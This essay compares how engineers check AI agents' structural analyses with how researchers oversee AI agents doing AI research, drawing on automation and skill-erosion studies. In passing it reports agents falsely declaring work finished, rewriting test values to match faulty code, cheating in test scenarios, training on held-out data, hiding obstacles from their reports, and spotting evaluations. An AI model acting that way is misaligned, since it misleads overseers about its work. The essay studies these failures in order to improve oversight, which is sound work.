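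Agents do best on routine structures. *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents that analyzed 20 building frames in three widely used programs, ten times each, and were right at least nine times out of ten on every frame.

Some of their other mistakes would worry a supervisor. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) describes a GPT model that left a copper base out of the object it was simulating. The model also assumed that density falls linearly with temperature, which works for small temperature differences, in a problem with a difference of 970 degrees Celsius. For a gas that starts at room temperature, that assumption would make the density negative. A student could find this error with one line of arithmetic, but would have to think to check.

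### Can other software do the checking?

Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, tested 15 models, including some of the strongest available, on 17 demanding finite element tasks. They had the models write programs from detailed specifications and compared the output with that of correct programs. In a single attempt, without running any code, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 87.1 percent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 82.4 percent.

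The ranking changed when the models had to write tests that accept a correct program and reject faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra led with 82.6 percent, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.9 percent.

Hamdi and colleagues also examined 249 cases in which an agent had checked its own program and then submitted a wrong one. In 73 percent of these cases the agent had tested too few situations, and in 70 percent it had relied on general properties, such as symmetry, that a wrong program can also have. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, tested a 3D program only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted mesh. The designers of Sleipner A could have found their error by testing distorted elements on a simple wall.

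In 28 percent of cases, the test repeated the program's own mistake. For one test, Moonshot's Kimi K3 calculated a correct stress, but when its program gave a different result, it replaced the correct value with one that matched the program. *Solver to System* (2026) describes a similar case, in which Google's Gemini 3.7 approved a faulty wave simulation after comparing its output with values from the same program.

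Hamdi and colleagues had one model write the program and another test it and decide when to submit it. The second model could run the program but not read its code, and this separate checking helped. In one task, Claude Fable 5.1's program matched a known solution almost perfectly. GPT-6 Astra then moved the whole edge of the object by the same amount, so the inside should have moved with it. A point inside moved to the wrong place, and the error turned out to be in one of the program's basic formulas. Software had performed the kind of experiment Lenhard recommends for understanding a model.

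When GPT-6 Astra wrote the programs and Claude Fable 5.1 tested them, 6 of 85 submissions were wrong. At that rate, an engineer who accepted 20 programs a year would receive one or two wrong ones. The pair did better than any agent working alone in the study, but its error rate is still too high for engineers to accept programs without checking them. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so the rate on everyday work should be lower.

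An engineer could also ask the same agent three times. For Claude Opus 5 with tools to run code, all three attempts succeeded about 77 percent of the time and all three failed about 3.5 percent of the time. In the other 19 percent, the engineer would see both right and wrong answers. Anyone can notice that answers disagree, but choosing between them takes some understanding of the problem. All three attempts can also make the same mistake and give matching answers.

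Automatic checkers also miss errors. *AI CFD Scientist* (2026) describes one that looks at images of the results. It caught all 12 runs with missing or badly wrong outputs, although the solver had finished each without reporting an error. But it approved runs that had stopped before the flow settled. To catch these, the paper proposes an ordinary program that measures whether the results are still changing.

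### Deciding what to simulate

In most of these tests, someone else had already defined the problem. Song and colleagues' prompts, for example, contain enough information to determine the equations, boundary conditions and material properties, but an engineer with a new building isn't given a prompt like that.

In *MechFoundry*, Luo, Conte and colleagues (2026) handed that decision to an agent too. Given only a few words, such as "a park bench", the agent, Claude Opus 5.5, decided how people use the object, what holds it up, how large the loads are and what each part is made of. It then generated a shape, ran the analysis and reviewed the result. It did this for 50 objects, from toothbrushes to landmarks, at an average of 6.5 minutes and $1.30 each. This is the best evidence so far that agents can take over the decisions that judgment had supposedly moved to.

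The quality of those decisions is less certain, because two panels of language models graded them and no human engineer did. The panels agreed with each other only slightly more than expected by chance. Both rated the supports and loads highly for 24 of the 50 objects, the materials for 19 and the shape for 15. It is not known how many of the other choices, if any, were bad.

The agent also did a rough calculation to compare with each result, as a careful engineer would. It treated the loaded part as a cantilever, fixed at one end and free at the other, which suits a hammer held by its handle. The roof beam has a support at each end, so the same calculation would give 90,000 foot-pounds instead of 22,500, and only an enormous error in the simulation would stand out. A hand check also needs an idealization, and a poor one makes the check nearly useless.

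Agents have more trouble with the professional programs that engineering offices use. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 306 tasks, and the best, Claude Opus 5, scored 44.7 out of 100. Only 6 of 168 attempts succeeded when the agent had to move a design through several programs. Part of the trouble was handling files. On four of these tasks, all 28 attempts failed, but 13 of 28 succeeded when the agents could choose their own software and method. The test did not include Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, which may do better.

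The two strongest models failed most often by reporting wrong work as finished, which accounted for 87 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures and 74 percent of Claude Opus 5's. In one run, an agent entered a load as a pressure when the task gave a force. Entering 1,000 newtons as 1,000 newtons per square meter on a face of 0.01 square meters, for example, would put only 10 newtons on the part. Hanson's check of the support forces would reveal the mistake at once.

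### Who answers for the result

Engineering bodies have responded mainly by restating who is responsible. The board of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) adopted a policy in July 2024 stating that civil engineers must keep responsibility for planning, design and public safety, and that AI cannot replace a licensed engineer's professional judgment.

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) wants people who design, deploy or oversee AI that directly affects public safety to meet the same standards as licensed engineers, so that the standards cover more than the person who signs. This would partly answer Petroski's worry about who writes the programs. The *generative artificial intelligence program* of the National Council of Structural Engineers Associations (NCSEA) offers a sample policy on AI use that firms of any size can adapt.

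ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), written for US engineering companies, applies the principle to itself. It discloses that AI helped with the analysis and drafting, and states that its author takes responsibility for every conclusion. *ACEC Research*, an HPAC trade article about the report, lists the need for firms to rethink how engineers develop judgment among the risks.

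These statements establish who is responsible for a mistake, which gives engineers a strong reason to look for one, but they don't give engineers the ability to find it. An engineer's signature on an AI agent's analysis protects the public only if that engineer could have recognized a flawed analysis and rejected it.

### Specifying the purpose and accepting the risk

Some people expect judgment to move once more, with engineers deciding what a structure is for, what would count as failure and how much risk is acceptable, and software doing the rest. *GURU* (2026) describes a step in that direction, an agent system for flow simulations on US Defense Department supercomputers. Its agents prepare and monitor the runs, while an established solver still computes the flow. The paper also cites a 2026 update to an aerospace planning document, which concluded that agents were not yet mature enough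 to replace the analyst.

The opposing view is that these remaining tasks don't need an engineer. Owners know what their buildings are for, and owners, insurers and lawmakers already decide how much risk to accept. If AI agents choose sound models and other agents check them, the engineer's experience adds little. Computational reliabilists could accept this view if the whole process had a good track record.

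The roof beam shows where the two views differ. An owner can say that the roof must hold the snow, but may not think to mention that the building next door will gain two stories next year, which could pile a new drift onto this roof. An experienced engineer would ask about neighboring buildings, and a good agent might too, since the building codes it has read discuss drifts. None of these tests measured whether agents ask such questions, because they gave the agent a complete problem or, in MechFoundry, told it to fill the gaps itself.

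For ordinary frames, the opposing view may soon be nearly right, since agents already analyze them correctly at least nine times in ten and a second agent can check the work. The view is much weaker for unusual structures, because the agent has fewer examples to follow, as the surrogates did with unfamiliar cars, and a simulation with a missing load or a wrong support can still finish without an error message.

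Firms may therefore need fewer engineers for routine work but still need people who can recognize when a case isn't routine. If agents take over the ordinary frames, firms will have to teach beginners this skill another way, such as by having them predict an answer before the agent runs or look for errors a senior colleague has planted in its work.

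## What does the engineering case say about people who oversee AI research?

AI researchers are also handing over the hands-on part of their work to AI. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in the filing for its stock market listing that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code the company added in September 2026 (LeMagIT, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, 2026). According to Infobae's report on the same filing, each engineer was adding more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, and engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line.

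At that rate nobody can review code by reading all of it. If an engineer added 100 lines a day in 2024, 45 times as much would be 4,500 lines, which would take more than 11 hours to read at 400 lines an hour.

Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Claude "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development. Anthropic's post gives that figure for August, with people supervising, up from under 1 percent in February. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, notes that the company published the figure alongside three measures of the pace of AI development. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the rise is probably more trustworthy than either figure.

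In ordinary use, people still do most of the framing. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent. In a typical session, the person decided most of what to do and Claude decided most of how to do it. People who knew more about the subject got more work out of each instruction. The relocation claim predicts this division of labor, but the data end in April and cover all kinds of users, few of whom were doing AI research.

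### An experiment with a missing load

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether removing repeated text from the training data makes a small language model better at arithmetic. An agent writes the code, trains one model on the full data and another on the cleaned data, and gives both the same test. It reports that the score rose from 60.4 to 61.0 percent. The table compares the parts of this job with those of the roof beam job.

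| Part of the work | Roof beam | Arithmetic experiment | A mistake that produces no error message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Ask whether the beam can carry the snow; treat it as a line on two points | Ask whether repeated text does harm; let a small model stand for a large one | The large model responds differently |
| Setting up | Choose the loads and supports | Choose the test questions and the length of training | Some test questions are also in the training data |
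| Checking | Compare the moment with *wL*²/8 | Repeat the training; read some of the answers | The gain is no bigger than chance |
| Deciding | Accept the beam or order a heavier one | Clean the data for the next large model, or leave it | The cleaning harms an ability the test didn't cover |

Test questions in the training data would play the same role in this experiment as the snowdrift in the engineering case. The models would have memorized some of the answers and scored too high, but both runs would still have finished normally.

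An engineer using a conventional program does all four parts, but the agent sets up the arithmetic experiment and usually makes the first check. When it leads a project, it also proposes what to try next. The researcher supervising it has less contact with the details than the roof engineer did, but has to catch the same kinds of mistakes.

### Bainbridge's operators

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described a job like this, held by people who watch automatic controls in industrial plants and on flight decks. She argued that designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator whatever tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator has to notice when the controls go wrong and take over, which requires skills the operator no longer gets to practice. Someone who used to bring the plant smoothly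 to a new setting may now overcorrect, so that the output swings above and below the target.

Knowledge fades as well. People best remember what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by operating it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a form of the erosion claim for control rooms. The concern was that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills.

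Bainbridge's most difficult point is that an operator who has to check a computer's decisions has been given "an impossible task." A company installs the computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, so nobody can check each decision as the computer makes it. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. But if human judgment wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to approve them.

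The engineering examples suggest that she overstated this. Anyone could check the two-span bridge by adding up its support forces, even though nobody could follow the computation. The monitor's task is impossible only when no short check exists or the monitor doesn't know enough to think of one.

Some of her evidence applies poorly to overseeing research. She cites experiments showing that people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a screen on which little happens. That matters for someone approving an agent's actions one by one, but a researcher can take a day over a finished report. Operators may also have only minutes to act in an emergency, while researchers rarely have to act that fast.

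Bainbridge's remedies fit AI research better. She suggests letting operators run the plant by hand briefly in each shift, or practice on a simulator if that isn't possible. She also says that if people have to monitor the details, the computer should make decisions using methods and at a pace they can follow, even when that is less efficient. An AI company could have its researchers run some experiments unaided and have agents make changes small enough to read, though this would slow the work the agents were meant to speed up. Bainbridge warns against making the real system fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. Colleagues who plant errors in an agent's work to keep reviewers alert should therefore do so in training exercises.

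*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed Lisanne Bainbridge's argument three decades later and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. It added an irony from cloud computing, which is so cheap that developers can bypass their company's procedures and end up with less dependable systems. Researchers with cheap agents face the same temptation to bypass procedures.

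### Measured effects on skill

Bainbridge argued mainly from control rooms. Researchers have since measured what happens to people who work with AI, mostly in other professions.

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who use AI at work and collected 936 examples. The workers' effort had shifted toward checking what the AI produced, fitting it into their work and keeping the task on course, much as the relocation claim would predict. But those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. The survey relied on people's descriptions of their own thinking, so it can't show how many mistakes they caught.

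In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers, more than half with at least seven years of experience, to complete two short tasks using a code library that was new to them. Half the programmers could use an AI assistant, and everyone then took a quiz without it.

The AI group averaged 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz and was not significantly faster. The biggest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, the skill an overseer needs most. Programmers without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned from this. Huston gave a similar explanation for older engineers' intuition.

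How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Four participants let it write all the code and averaged 39 percent on the quiz. Two others also let it write the code but then asked it questions until they understood the code, and they averaged 86 percent. These groups are too small to prove much, and the participants chose their own approach, so the high scorers may have done better because they were more curious.

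*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes larger trials with a similar pattern. In a trial among about a thousand high school students, a GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48 percent, but those who used it scored 17 percent lower than other students on a later exam without the tutor. In another trial, 968 people practiced empathic conversation while an AI evaluated and coached them, and their skill improved by almost a standard deviation. If the pattern holds for research, a beginner would learn more by designing an experiment and having an agent criticize it than by reviewing the agent's design.

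These trials are about learning. The best-known evidence that experts lose a skill they already have comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the colon for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarizes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had begun using AI to spot adenomas. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the AI arrived and 22.4 percent in the three months after.

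The later patients included more men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate. But the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination also hardly changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

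A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of patients before the AI was introduced and 27.2 percent after it was removed. The seven inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI, but kept no significant gain without it.

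This result is less reassuring than it looks, because the statistical uncertainty for the experienced doctors still allows a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one, and because three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Evidence that training with AI helps doctors is also thin. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI did better on quality measures afterward, but they studied only six doctors.

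Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed the medical evidence and concluded that signs of harm come from single studies or weak designs. The review also describes a randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis in which physicians with GPT-4 scored 76 percent, physicians without it scored 74 percent, and the model alone scored 92 percent. The physicians couldn't tell when the model was right and they were wrong, even though they hadn't lost any skill. People supervising an AI researcher more capable than they are could likewise reject good work.

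### Who chooses the next experiment?

If AI takes over the setup and much of the checking, people could still contribute research taste, which is the ability to choose worthwhile problems and experiments and to interpret the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the part of research taste that concerns experiments.

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended tasks typical of AI development, such as selecting training data. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran them. At least two of the 24 human experts attempted each task with the same agent, and the best human attempt on each task served as the comparison. Models and experts had up to 40 hours on one powerful chip. A model that reached the expert's score in half the computing time would rate 2.

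Claude Opus 5.5 was rated 2.3, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs, most of which was presumably their pay. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, an earlier test on published papers, found that the models of its time were no better than people.

The experts were still better than Claude Fable 5.1 at deciding whether a result meant anything. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the model rarely repeated a run, while the strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs and then ignored any gain smaller than that variation.

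In the arithmetic experiment, training the same model twice gives slightly different scores because each run starts from random values. Suppose the score without any change averages 60.4 percent over many runs, and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. A useless change then has about a 12 percent chance of reaching 61.0 in one run. If an agent tries ten useless changes, the chance that at least one reaches 61.0 is 1 − 0.885¹⁰, or about 70 percent. Averaging four runs of each change halves the standard deviation and cuts the 70 percent chance to about 8 percent. A researcher can make this check without reading any of the agent's code.

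Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none that used a truly new idea. None of the experts' submissions did either, so we can infer little from this about what people can contribute. About 72 percent of the experts' submissions combined existing methods, and the better model runs mostly did the same.

TasteVal supplied the problem and a reliable score to aim for, both of which a researcher normally has to work out. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of the tasks, explaining only that one existed, the rating of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks the drop could be chance, and the experts never tried the harder version. But a drop makes sense to an engineer, because choosing what to measure is part of framing a problem, and a model that is given the measure skips that judgment.

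Models are also improving at less clearly defined choices. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment that tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than the human researcher at difficult moments in real projects. Claude scored 51 percent in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026.

Research taste is hardest to measure when experts disagree about what good research is. To build the TASTE test, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 write research proposals on AI safety and asked safety researchers to rate them. Anthropic kept only pairs of proposals on which the raters largely agreed. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *TASTE*, distinguishes research that is easy to verify from research that isn't, and expresses doubt that training on one hard-to-verify test would carry over to others. TasteVal's tasks are all easy to verify, so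 its results are most informative about work that needs the least human supervision.

### What a checked proof settles

In mathematics, software can take over much of the checking. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics. That left nearly 400 for people to read.

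A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules, so it rejects an argument with a wrong sign in the middle. This corresponds to verification in engineering but is stronger, because a study with three meshes only estimates the error left in a simulation.

A proof checker such as Lean can accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so it evaluates 3 − 5 as 0 unless the user asks for a different kind of number, and it will accept a proof that the answer is 0. A mathematician who meant ordinary subtraction would have proved the wrong thing, much as an engineer can have an accurate solution for a beam with the wrong supports. Somebody still has to compare the formal statement with the original question. That is far less work than reading the whole proof, and it is a clear example of judgment moving from the calculation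 to the framing of the problem.

A proof checker can verify little of most AI research. Someone has to train a model to find out whether cleaner data improves its arithmetic. Software could prove that the agent's code averages the scores correctly, but that proof would not show whether the test questions had leaked into the training data.

### What engineers can rely on

An engineer knows roughly what moment to expect in the roof beam before running a simulation, because the equations are two centuries old. No formula gives the score that a new training method should reach. The nearest substitute is a forecast from earlier experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, and the best models' accuracy was about halfway between that of repeating the previous score and the limit set by random variation. A researcher who gets a surprising result therefore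 has weaker grounds than an engineer for suspecting a mistake.

AI researchers have an advantage over the owner of a roof, because they can train and test the real thing as often as they can afford to. But an AI model, unlike a concrete wall, may behave differently when it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it, reports more signs than before that the model could detect when it was being evaluated.

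AI agents sometimes break the rules to get a better score, which a structural program doesn't do even when its answer is badly wrong. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 with results from 25 test scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. A researcher who accepted 20 runs would have about a 57 percent chance of accepting at least one dishonest result at the 4.1 percent rate, and about a 15 percent chance at the 0.8 percent rate. Rates on everyday work may be quite different from rates in scenarios that a security company designed.

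Careful task design helps prevent cheating. Jaffe and Sherburn found none in the final submissions of the strongest models, which they credit partly to how they wrote the instructions and restricted what the agents could do. Across all their runs, the most common violation was training on data set aside for measuring progress. This inflates the score, as the leaked arithmetic questions did, but here an agent caused the problem.

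Agents can also fail to report problems. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced these omissions. Bainbridge wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously," and a structural program does so when it stops because it can't find an input file. An agent may instead work around the missing file and hand in a report that looks complete.

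So the engineers' habits carry over only partly. Adding up the support forces is a useful check because nothing in the program is trying to make the sum come out right. If a researcher tells an agent which check its work must pass, the agent may aim to pass that check. This makes independent review, which caught most of the errors in Hanson's interviews, more important, and the reviewer should look at the raw output as well as the agent's summary.

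AI research is also changing faster than structural engineering did. Structural engineers had about thirty years between the first industrial finite element programs and cheap desktop software, and firms employed people trained in hand calculation long after that. The share of Anthropic's research led by Claude rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months. On TasteVal, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported on November 3 that Anthropic thought it was close to its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. A week later, an amended filing said the company had met that threshold, judging by the models it expects to build.

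This speed affects the two claims differently. Most of today's overseers learned research by writing their own code, so the loss that Bainbridge expected in later generations has had little time to appear. But a computational reliabilist would want a long record before trusting an agent, and each model stays in use for only a few months. The small tasks through which Gainsburg's veterans learned may also disappear before anyone designs another way for beginners to learn. Employers can keep some of those tasks for people, as Braverman's account of machinery implies, though a company racing its competitors has little reason to.

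### Who draws the comparison

People who compare AI oversight with older kinds of automation usually start from Bainbridge and leave out structural engineering. Lee and colleagues cite her to explain why workers who hand over routine tasks may be unprepared for the exceptions. *AI and the ironies of automation*, an essay by a software practitioner, applies her paper point by point to office work that AI agents do while a person watches. Shen and Tamkin mention factory robots and accounting software, and note that people are still responsible for the result. Microsoft Research's blog quotes Advait Sarkar, a researcher there and a coauthor of the Lee survey, on the danger of becoming a "professional validator of robots' opinions."

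Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, conducted 53 interviews, and found both hope and concern about the change.

People who doubt the argument question one of its premises. Osmani doubts that the Polish study shows a loss of skill, and Pedersen and colleagues found no loss. Anthropic's study of coding sessions suggests that expertise still helps when an agent writes the code, which is closer to MacLeod's view of computers than to Ferguson's.

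The TasteVal results pose the most serious challenge, although Jaffe and Sherburn don't use them to argue against oversight. An engineer's judgment is worth preserving because it catches things the program can't. If a model chooses experiments better than the experts do, and another model checks them, a researcher who insists on approving each step might mostly slow the work down, like the physicians who scored far below the model they were consulting. That argument is strong for problems with a trustworthy score but much weaker for deciding whether a score measures the right thing, because the agents did worst when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score and left them to work that out.
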